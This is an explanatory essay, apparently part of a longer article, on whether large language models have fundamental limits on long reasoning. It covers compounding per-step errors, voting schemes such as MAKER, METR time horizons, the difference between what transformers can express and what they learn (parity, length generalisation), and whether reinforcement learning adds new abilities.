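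Newer models are clearly better at block stacking. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeeded on tasks similar to Blocks World. Gemini 3.0 Pro spent roughly the same number of thinking tokens on each logical step, so its reasoning chains grew in proportion to the number of steps. The shrinking chains reported in 2025 are therefore not a general feature of reasoning models.

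Recent models can still fail at long procedures when they have no tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a different kind of task, with adjustable depth. Without tools, Sol solved all 10 problems at depth 15 and Opus solved 6 of 10, but each solved only 3 of 100 at depth 127. At depth 255, Sol solved one and Opus solved none. Every request at the two greater depths ran to completion, so interrupted answers don't explain the failures. With tools, accuracy at depth 255 was 88%.

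### Which limit explains which failures

The evidence supports different explanations for different parts of the original collapse.

| Puzzle | Size | Most likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 13 disks or more | Token-budget limit |
| Tower of Hanoi | 10 to 12 disks | Mostly learned behaviour, with the token budget as a possible further cause |
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 to 9 disks | Learned-behaviour limit |
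| River Crossing | 6 pairs or more, boat for three | No solution exists |
| River Crossing | 3 to 5 pairs | Learned-behaviour limit |
| Checker Jumping and Blocks World | Sizes where models collapsed | Probably a learned-behaviour limit |

A forward-pass limit does not seem to explain the Hanoi failures at seven disks or more. The required answer listed only moves, so unless the model wrote the positions of the disks elsewhere, it had to work them out from the list each time it wrote a move. In theory this is easy for a transformer, because each disk is on the peg where its latest move put it, and attention can find the latest entry of a given kind, as it does in Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine. The models also failed in tests by Su and colleagues, which showed them the current position after every move.

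The learned-behaviour limit in the Tower of Hanoi probably has two parts. The shortened answers and the difference between 10 and 12 disks suggest that models often did not work through the whole solution. The failures when models gave only a few moves at a time suggest that they also made mistakes when they did work through the moves. The published accuracy figures can't show how large each part was, because a shortened answer and a full answer with one wrong move both count as failures.

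## Do small errors at each step put a ceiling on long reasoning?

A model that knows a method can still fail on a long problem if it occasionally gets a step wrong, as probably happened in some of the 2025 puzzle tests. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, popularized a general version of this argument in 2023. If each step is right with probability p, then n steps are all right with probability pⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun applied this to tokens, arguing that each new token has some chance of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, so a long enough answer is almost certain to be wrong. He concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

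### How fast errors add up

| Error rate per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | Steps at which the chance is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | about 693,000 |

The figure of 37% appears twice because 0.99¹⁰⁰ and 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ are almost equal. In both cases the model makes one error on average. If e is the error rate per step, the chance of a flawless run, pⁿ, is close to exp(−en) when e is small. It falls to one half at about 0.69/e steps.

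So the formula alone does not set a fixed ceiling. A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can reason for ten times as many steps. There is a ceiling only if something stops the error rate from falling below a certain level, and the formula gives no reason to think that anything does.

Akshit Sinha and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on single steps looks like a tiny improvement on a benchmark of short questions, but lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. People who judge progress by short questions can therefore conclude that models have nearly stopped improving, even though the length of task the models can complete is growing quickly.

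The version about tokens must also be consistent with the fact that models now solve hard problems with chains of tens of thousands of tokens. If each token independently had a 1% chance of being fatal, a chain of 10,000 would succeed about twice in 10⁴⁴ attempts. So either fatal tokens are extremely rare or models often recover from bad ones. Both are plausible, since many tokens only affect the wording, and a reasoning model can notice a wrong intermediate result and go back.

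### What changes when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that errors are independent of one another, that the error rate stays constant and that nothing corrects a wrong step.

Correcting errors makes the largest difference. Suppose a system makes three independent attempts at every step and takes the majority answer. If each attempt has an error rate of e, the majority is wrong with probability at most 3e² − 2e³, so an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%. The chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 97%. With five attempts per step, the error rate falls to about 0.001%, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is about 99%. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of attempts, while the error rate falls exponentially.

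The vote has to take place at every step. At 1% error per step, a 1,000-step attempt succeeds about once in 23,000 tries, so a vote among finished answers would rarely include a correct one.

Checking works in much the same way as voting. If a model notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors, it can take ten times as many steps. But it can only repair errors it recognises. In Xin's experiment with the boxes, models almost never returned to the true sequence after a false line, so pⁿ would describe their performance fairly well.

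Independence can fail in two ways that have opposite effects. If a model makes the same mistake in every attempt at a particular step, voting can't correct it. If this happens on one step in 10,000, no number of votes can lower the per-step error rate below 0.01%, and the system has an even chance of failing within about 6,900 steps.

Errors can also cluster in particular problems, which raises the overall success rate. If a model makes no errors on half of its problems and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average error rate is 1%. It completes 100 steps without an error 57% of the time, compared with 37% if the error rate were 1% on every problem. The average error rate isn't enough to predict how often a model will finish.

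### Errors that lead to more errors

Experiments can test whether the error rate stays constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the facts for long tasks, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Larger models kept going correctly for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. But accuracy on each step fell as the task went on.

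The length of the text was only part of the reason. Models were also more likely to err when their earlier mistakes were in the context window, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models still showed the effect, but letting models reason before each answer removed it. Self-conditioning makes new errors more frequent, which differs from Xin's result, where the models only carried one error forward.

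Self-conditioning, in which a model imitates errors in its own earlier output, does not affect the chance of a flawless run, because there are no errors to imitate before the first one. It matters for tasks where a model could recover from an error, because it makes more errors likely just when the model needs to find and repair one. A system can avoid this by giving each step to a fresh copy of the model that sees none of the earlier output.

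### A million moves without an error

The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. To have an even chance of completing it without correction, a model would need an error rate of no more than about 7 in 10 million moves. With a majority vote among three independent attempts at each move, it would have the same chance even if each attempt had an error rate of about one in 2,100.

Elliot Meyerson and colleagues completed this puzzle with a system called MAKER, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Before choosing a model, they estimated how often different models got a single move wrong and used those rates to project the cost of the full run. For each move, MAKER sampled answers until one led the others by a set number of votes. It also discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, which the researchers call red-flagging.

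A small lead is enough, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and a single attempt is wrong 1% of the time. If the system stops when one answer leads by k votes, the wrong answer wins with probability 1/(1 + 99ᵏ). With a lead of three, that is about one in a million, so the system has about a one-in-three chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves. With a lead of four, the chance is about 99%, and each move takes slightly more than four attempts on average.

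MAKER is a clear counterexample to the claim that errors must accumulate in any long process built on a language model. It is more limited as evidence about reasoning, because its designers had already divided the task into single moves and supplied the rule for choosing each one.

The arithmetic above also applies largely because the task was divided into moves. Every prompt was about the same length, so the millionth move was no harder than the first, and no call was shown earlier errors. Voting also needs each step to have one recognisable right answer. It would be much harder to use on a mathematical proof or a large program, where ten good attempts might take ten different approaches, and where someone first has to work out what the steps are.

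### A claimed horizon of 19 to 31 steps

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that errors put a ceiling on the reasoning of a model working alone, and that the ceiling comes from the architecture. They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5, mainly on a puzzle in which the model must put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping only neighbouring items. The shortest solutions take between 1 and 60 swaps.

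With an ordinary chain of thought, GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that need 10 swaps, 34% of those that need 30 and under 10% of those that need more than 50. Guo and colleagues define a model's horizon as the depth at which its accuracy crosses 50%. GPT-4o's horizon was 22 swaps, and all twelve models had horizons between 19 and 31. On puzzles that need more than 20 swaps, the models scored between 17% and 42% with a chain of thought, and between 76% and 94% when they could use a tool.

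The paper explains the decline with an error rate that rises along the chain. For GPT-4o, the fitted curve starts at 2% and adds a tenth of a percentage point with each step. The chance of d correct steps is then at most about

exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²).

A constant rate of 2% would give a horizon of about 35 steps, and the growing part lowers it to 22. For a success rate of 95%, the horizon is only 2.4 steps. A thesis also called *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes the range of 19 to 31 as a wall and treats it as a specification for engineers. But a constant error rate is enough to explain its example for legal compliance work, in which a chain of 12 steps with a 3% error rate at each step goes wrong 31% of the time, because 0.97¹² is 0.69.

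According to Guo and colleagues, the error rate rises because attention spreads over more and more text and picks out the current state less clearly. They prove a bound on how much information attention can carry, but it is far too loose to explain the failures. For a model of about GPT-4o's assumed size, the bound is about 18,000 bits, while specifying an arrangement of 16 items takes about 44. They get the horizon from the fitted curve, which they acknowledge they can't derive from the bound.

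Their measurements of attention provide limited support. In five open-weight models, attention became more spread out as accuracy fell, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. But both change with depth, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. By the paper's estimate, the measured spreading explains only about 11% of the growth in the error rate. The rest would have to come from weaker attention to the important tokens, which the researchers did not measure separately.

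The main evidence for an architectural ceiling is a training experiment. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 solutions of the shortest possible length. Accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps rose by 0.9 percentage points. The gain was 6.2 points at depth 5 and 0.2 at depth 45, and changing the mix of easy and hard examples made little difference. They reasoned that training should have recovered at least 5 points if the difficulty of individual steps had caused the failures, but they set that threshold themselves rather than taking it from anyone who holds the rival view.

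One small model and 5,000 examples are not enough to establish what the architecture permits. The researchers say that separating a limit of capacity from a shortage of data would take larger models and datasets. Two other results in the paper also fit poorly with a ceiling set by architecture. OpenAI's o3-mini had a longer horizon than the larger o3, which the researchers attribute to how o3-mini reasons. In failed solutions, 21% of the errors were stopping too early, which better training could plausibly change.

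Among four open-weight models, the horizon rose from 19 or 20 steps at 7 to 8 billion parameters to 28 steps at 70 to 72 billion. Guo and colleagues relate this increase to network width, but note that parameter count explains it at least as well. On that trend, doubling the horizon would take about 76 times as many parameters, which would be a serious obstacle if developers could change only model size.

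The task has an easy solution. The grader accepts any sequence of swaps that reaches the target, so a model can find two neighbours in the wrong order relative to the target, swap them, write down the new row and repeat. Each swap brings the row one step closer to the target, so the model never has to search ahead, and each line depends only on the previous line and the target. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine implies that a suitable transformer could carry out this procedure at any length, provided its numerical precision grows slowly with the text.

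Trained models have also gone past the supposed horizon on similar tasks. The small transformers that He and colleagues trained wrote out the results of 128 rearrangements without a mistake, although they had only 60 possible results to distinguish. In Xin's test, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters was right 99.7% of the time after 24 swaps. If its error rate had grown as quickly as in the curve for GPT-4o, its accuracy would have been at most about 74%, even with no errors at the start. Xin's test used only four boxes and supplied the swaps in the prompt, so the tasks are not equally hard. Still, these results make it unlikely that attention itself must cause a model to lose track within 31 steps.

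The success with tools doesn't settle the cause either. The tool was an exact solver for the whole puzzle, so the model only had to call it correctly and copy out the answer. This shows how useful a solver is, and Guo and colleagues accept that an imperfect tool would help less. The token budget doesn't seem to be the problem, since cutting the context window of Llama 3.3 70B from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 left its horizon at about 28 steps. The horizons of 19 to 31 steps are therefore best described as a learned-behaviour limit of these twelve models, with the reasoning models running at medium effort.

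### How long a task can models complete?

Few real tasks consist of equal steps that a researcher can count. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how many hours it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Models can use tools, and METR checks whether each one had a large enough token budget, so the horizon describes performance with ample resources.

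The first results, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent data give a doubling time of about four months. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. These results show no sign of a fixed number of steps at which models stop.

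The record also provides a test of the pⁿ argument. If a model failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. The original study found that it was about a fifth as long, so success falls off more gradually than the simple formula predicts. This comparison is rough because METR fits a single two-parameter curve to all of a model's results. METR (2026) explained in January that the 80% horizon is therefore not a fully independent measurement, and that a model that improves on very hard tasks can even appear to get worse at the 80% level.

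Repeated runs give clearer evidence. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have had the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks, compared with the two-thirds that METR observed. So most of GPT-5's failures near its horizon came from tasks it could not do in that set-up, rather than from random slips on tasks it could do. More attempts at the tasks it could not do would not have helped much.

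Statisticians and METR's own staff have raised several problems with the horizons:

- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.
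- METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Choices like this matter more as models solve nearly all of the available tasks.
- *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four reasonable statistical models that fit the results equally well. They agree about the past and disagree strongly about the future, so the data can't show whether the growth will continue, speed up or level off.

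The first of these makes a "doubling" less meaningful, and the others make exact values and forecasts less reliable. None of them gives much reason to doubt the large increase since 2019.

A more practical criticism is that METR's tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic grading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR horizons, estimated from models' scores on a general capability index, with internal data from two companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its own research tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap could come from the estimates, since Naam did not compare the same tasks. But METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

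In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title says the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

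Training is a more likely explanation for these failures than compounding errors. Developers can automatically reward a model for a correct program or proof, but good judgment about what is worth testing is much harder to reward. Compounding errors are a less obvious cause because scoring an argument need not take many steps, and a model could carry out every step of designing a test competently and still choose a test that nobody needs.

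### Being right once and being right every time

The value of p also varies widely between kinds of step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants.

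The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The weakest model in Kelly and colleagues' main comparison scored 18.6%. The pⁿ formula would lead us to expect a drop of this kind, since four independent answers at 97% each would all be right only 89% of the time.

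When Kelly and colleagues gave models credit for succeeding at least once in several tries, the top five models scored 100%. These models could therefore answer correctly but did not do so every time, which makes their failures learned-behaviour limits. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

The scores probably understate how reliable the models are on simple steps, because the researchers kept only original questions that at least one of five test models had got wrong. But the scores still show why a single error rate can be misleading. An agent that reads each picture like these correctly 97% of the time would read 30 in a row correctly only about 40% of the time, even if it never made a mistake in its written reasoning.

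## Does a failure to learn a method show that the architecture cannot carry it out?

A model may fail at a certain kind of problem on every attempt even though its architecture could solve it with different weights. Training explores only a tiny part of the possible weight settings, so it can miss the ones that work. Researchers call a task expressible if some setting of the weights solves it, and learnable if training finds such a setting.

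### Parity can be expressed but is hard to learn

Parity, or whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, most clearly shows the gap between failing to learn a method and being unable to carry it out. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that no one-layer transformer can compute parity at every length, but some two-layer transformers can. They also constructed a four-layer transformer with ordinary attention that computes parity in a single pass, because two-layer solutions rely on unrealistic features.

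Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer transformers on strings labelled only with the right answer. When trained on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings, the networks got 50% to 59% of those examples right, where guessing would get about half. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so memorising a short table would have been enough. The networks encoded positions differently from the four-layer construction, but a lack of layers can't explain the failure.

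Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer an explanation based on sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. For parity, that is every bit. But one flip barely changes an average over a long string, a fact Hahn's 2020 proof already used. To give the opposite answer, the network has to magnify that tiny difference, which it can do when it rescales its internal values. Small changes to the weights then greatly change the magnification. Hahn and Rofin proved that on long strings, even a slight random change to the weights of a transformer that computes parity ruins many of its answers. Training adjusts weights gradually to reduce error, which makes such an isolated solution hard to reach.

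The theorem is about very long inputs, so it can't fully explain a failure at eight bits. Hahn and Rofin's own networks, which were a different kind of transformer, sometimes learned parity for strings of up to 30 bits. In runs with 25 bits, the error dropped suddenly as the network became much more sensitive to changes in its weights. So even the failure to learn parity depends on the training set-up.

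Having the network write the running parity after every bit removes the difficulty, because each step then depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input. Hahn and Rofin found that networks trained this way stayed robust to small changes in their weights even at lengths of around 300.

### Why intermediate answers help training

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a harder version in which the answer is the parity of a hidden subset of the bits that the network has to discover. With 64 bits of which 32 count, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets. On random strings, the parities of any two different subsets agree exactly half the time, so a nearly correct guess at the subset does no better than a completely wrong one. The gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, is therefore almost the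 same whichever subset is right. Kim and Suzuki proved that if the gradient contains even tiny worst-case errors, no gradient-based method can find the subset in a reasonable number of steps.

They then added intermediate answers to the training data. The first of these combine pairs of hidden bits, and later ones combine pairs of earlier results until they reach the final answer. Each intermediate answer depends on only two earlier values, so the gradient is enough to identify those two. A one-layer transformer that writes out these steps can then learn the task in a single update. The proof makes this easier by giving the network a built-in operation for combining two bits, so it has to learn only which values to combine.

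Ordinary algebra can quickly find the hidden subset from the strings and final answers alone, so the examples contain enough information to identify it. Gradient training on final answers still fails to find the subset.

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues proposed a general measure of this difficulty, called globality. It is the smallest number of input tokens that a learner must consider together, in addition to overall token frequencies, to do noticeably better than guessing. In their cycle task, the input lists the connections of a graph that is either one ring of 2n points or two rings of n, and the network must determine whether two given points are joined by a path. Any n − 1 connections look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once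 n reached 7.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that transformers can efficiently learn to beat guessing only when globality stays fixed as the input grows. Under technical assumptions, they prove that training fails on a variant of the cycle task. Globality doesn't explain every failure, though. Parity over the whole string has very low globality because the number of 1s determines it, so by this measure it should be easy to learn.

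The researchers extended their proof to networks that can write extra tokens but get no guidance about what to write, so extra tokens don't help by themselves. Training on useful intermediate steps did make the cycle task learnable.

### The same task under different training

Altabaa and colleagues also gave their tasks to five large language models with reasoning switched off. The table compares these models with small transformers trained specifically on each task. Inputs had up to 256 items for the small transformers and up to 128 for the language models.

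| Task | Small transformers | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s | Learned | Failed as inputs grew |
| Find the item at a given position in a list | Learned | Failed as inputs grew |
| Decide whether a graph contains a given connection | Not learned from answers alone | Solved |
| Find the parity of a string | Not learned | Failed |

The language models' failures on the first two tasks are weak evidence of a limit on transformers in general, since much smaller transformers learned both. On the graph task, by contrast, small transformers failed when the researchers graded only the final answer, but could learn it when the researchers graded their output for every connection during training.

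Seven theories of what transformers can do in one pass were poor predictors of which tasks small transformers learned in the study. The TC0 theorem allows 17 of the 19 tasks, but the transformers learned only some of those, and the theorem's classification matched the training results on 10 of the 19. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only limits what a single pass can do. Some theories correctly classify parity as hard but for the wrong reason. They treat it as inexpressible, although Kozachinskiy and colleagues constructed a transformer that computes it.

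With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at sizes up to 128. The exceptions included binary addition, which can be done with one short step per digit.

### Learning a method that works at any length

A network that does well on problems of the lengths it was trained on may still fail on longer ones. Researchers call success on the longer problems length generalisation. They test for it to find out whether the network has learned a general method or one that works only at the lengths it has seen.

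The way a network encodes position can determine whether training succeeds. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of 8 to 32 items and tested them on up to 256, using 27 combinations of three network sizes and nine position encodings. On a task that requires finding the previous occurrence of a symbol and copying what came after it, 5 combinations succeeded at every length. On a task that requires tracking nested brackets of unlimited depth, only one combination succeeded, and only in one of its five training runs. A researcher who had tried only the other 26 could easily have reported that the architecture could not do the task.

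Addition gives a similar example. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* describes work by Tom Goldstein's group, which trained transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits and tested them on 100-digit sums. Accuracy was 98% with extra information about the position of each digit and about 3% without it.

The form of the written steps matters too. Abbe and colleagues trained networks to treat each intermediate result as a fresh starting point. Networks trained this way on 30-bit parities worked on strings of 50 to 55 bits, and with one format, networks trained on four-digit additions could add 26-digit numbers. These are improvements, but a network that had learned the general method perfectly would not be limited to 55 bits.

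In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), how well networks handled problems longer than those in training depended on the structure of the task. They were nearly perfect on much longer problems when the task worked like moving a clock hand, where exactly one operation leads from any position to any other. When the task was built from general permutations, where many operations can lead from one position to another, they could handle problems only up to a fixed multiple of the training length.

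The researchers then had the network solve problems about twice as long as before and trained it on its own answers. Repeating this several times brought performance up to the level of the easier tasks. The network improved without a stronger model to learn from, so further training could overcome its first limit.

A system can also avoid the problem by keeping each stretch of text from becoming unusually long. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, a network solving Sudoku did this by replacing its working with summaries. Each stretch was about as long as in training, although the total length of the reasoning varied by orders of magnitude. This is much easier than true length generalisation, which is still hard to achieve reliably over large increases in length.

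### "Faith and Fate" and the logic puzzles

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, made the best-known case that language models imitate familiar solutions instead of learning general methods. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multi-digit multiplication, a problem about choosing numbers from a sequence, and logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues such as "the Englishman lives in the red house" to work out the attributes of every house. According to Quanta Magazine, GPT-4 solved all the puzzles with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five of each.

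The researchers represented each solution as a computation graph, in which each point is an intermediate result and arrows show which earlier results it depends on. In a logic puzzle, the graph starts with the clues, passes through partly filled grids and ends with the complete grid. The length of the longest path is the number of steps the solver has to take in sequence.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 41,000 puzzles with at most four houses and four attributes. The model was close to perfect on new puzzles of the sizes it had seen, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training on written-out steps did not solve this problem. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

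To learn how the model reached correct answers, Dziri and colleagues searched its training data for pieces of the computation graphs from the multiplication and number-sequence tests. Pieces of the problems it solved appeared much more often in training than pieces of the problems it got wrong. The paper's explanation is subgraph matching, in which the model recognises familiar parts of a solution and joins them without carrying out the whole method. The evidence is a correlation, and problems with familiar pieces may be easier for other reasons, but it fits well with the sharp drop in accuracy outside the training range. In the logic puzzles, GPT-4 also often reached a correct intermediate result from a faulty step, which suggests memorisation or guessing.

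The paper adds a version of the compounding-error argument that allows for recovery. Suppose a model applies the same operation n times, makes an error with probability ε at each step, and returns from a wrong state to the right one with probability at most c. If sₙ is the probability of being right after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁).

The first term covers a correct state that stays correct, and the second covers a wrong state that recovers. As n grows, the bound on the right-hand side approaches c/(c + ε), where c is the recovery rate and ε is the error rate. With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 0.1%, the model ends up correct at most 9% of the time. Raising the recovery rate to 9% raises the limit to 90%. Dziri and colleagues expected recovery to be rare because they assumed that a model would return to a correct state only by chance, but that may not be true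 of a model that checks its work.

The argument also doesn't depend on any property of transformers. As the researchers note, it applies to any system that estimates each step with some error. That would include a person doing long multiplication, so the argument can't show that transformers are the problem.

The paper's conclusions varied in strength. It stated that transformers can express all three tasks and suggested that they "could be inherently limited" when used without help. It recommended adding planning modules or methods for refining answers, and invited researchers with larger budgets to push the tests further. But it also described generating text in sequence as a fundamental challenge that asking for step-by-step solutions could not resolve. The experiments were too narrow to support this last claim, because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3 and trained it by imitation.

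In January 2025, Quanta Magazine said the findings suggested "a hard limit" on the abilities of language models. But the article restricted Dziri's result to models trained only to predict the next word. It also quoted Haotian Ye, whose team had studied what models can do in theory with chains of thought, as warning that training determines how much of this real models achieve.

### Can reinforcement learning add new abilities?

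Reasoning models start as base models trained to predict the next word, and developers often train them further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve but doesn't teach them new ways to reason.

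The evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance on every problem, while the trained model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 1% and the trained model 50%, but with 256 attempts the base model's score rises to about 92% while the trained model's stays at 50%.

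Yue and colleagues found a less extreme version of this pattern on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them.

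Distillation trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Distillation changes the weights but not the architecture, so the base model's limit can't have been a limit of its architecture. Even if reinforcement learning never let a model solve problems its base model couldn't, that would be a limit of one training method.

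On long tasks, pass@k does not clearly separate greater reliability from new ability. Suppose reinforcement learning cuts a model's error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%. On a task that takes 1,000 correct steps in a row, pass@256 would rise from about 1% to nearly 100%, although the model would have learned no new kind of step.

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods. They found only small differences among six reinforcement learning algorithms, but left open whether training on a much larger scale would let the trained models surpass their base models. A reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model if a curriculum controls the order or difficulty of the training problems.

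Training on easier versions of a hard problem should help because they can provide the first successes. A model that never solves the hard problem never receives a reward for it, so ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to build on. The experiments in which a network learned from its own answers to progressively longer problems worked in a similar way, although they used small networks and artificial tasks. Settling the question for the largest current models would require comparing them with their own base models over many attempts.

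### A puzzle solver that fails one move from the end

Tests usually start with easy problems and get harder until the model fails. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows that this can be misleading. In the 15 puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia trained a small GPT model on a million solutions, each written as the starting board followed by the moves. The model had no other training.

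The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 randomly scrambled boards. Memorisation can't explain this, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements and the model had seen only a million starting boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made several unnecessary moves and then tried an illegal one. It also failed when the board was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves probabilities of over 97%.

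Bhatia traces the failure to the training data. Only about one random board in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so the model had probably never seen a solution that started from such a board. Yet almost every solution it wrote ended with a board one move from completion, followed by the correct last move. The same model could therefore make this move at the end of a long solution but not at the start of a short one, which neither the architecture nor the difficulty of the move can explain. A tester who started with the easiest boards and stopped at the first failure would have concluded that the model could not play at all.

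The forum post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes simple tasks, including a sliding puzzle, that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. Its author is certain that training on these tasks would fix every failure. But the post argues that if all of a model's other training doesn't prepare it for something so simple, the architecture may not be capable of novel reasoning.

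Poor transfer to new tasks is a better objection than any single failure, because nobody can train a model on every task in advance. But the objection still blames the architecture alone for a result that the architecture and the training produced together. Poor transfer would be stronger evidence against transformers if it continued under very different training, or if another architecture transferred better after the same training.

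### When a learned-behaviour limit points to something deeper

A failure is better evidence of a deeper limit when it persists across larger models, different training data and different training methods. Changing the architecture while keeping the training the same also helps test for such a limit.

Parity without written steps comes closest to meeting this standard. Researchers have repeatedly reported difficulty with long strings since 2020, and Hahn and Rofin's theorem explains why it should get worse with length whatever the training data. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, learn parity easily and apply what they learn to longer strings. The transformer architecture therefore very probably contributes to the failure by making the solution hard to find, even though transformers can express parity. The difficulty largely disappears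 when the network learns to write intermediate results.

The evidence on length generalisation is more mixed. Failures are common across tasks and network sizes, but changes to position encoding, the format of the steps or the training sequence have often extended the range of lengths that models can handle. This points to a weakness in how transformers usually learn, but it doesn't show that there is a fixed length they can't exceed.

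The failures in "Faith and Fate" persisted when Dziri and colleagues added written steps, and further training on multiplication didn't help. But they didn't fine-tune larger models or use reinforcement learning, so the results are only weak evidence about the architecture. Yue and colleagues varied the model family, the size and the reinforcement learning algorithm, so their finding is stronger evidence about reinforcement learning as practised in early 2025. Their distillation result shows that the finding can't be extended to the architecture.

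## Which limits would remain with unlimited steps and memory?

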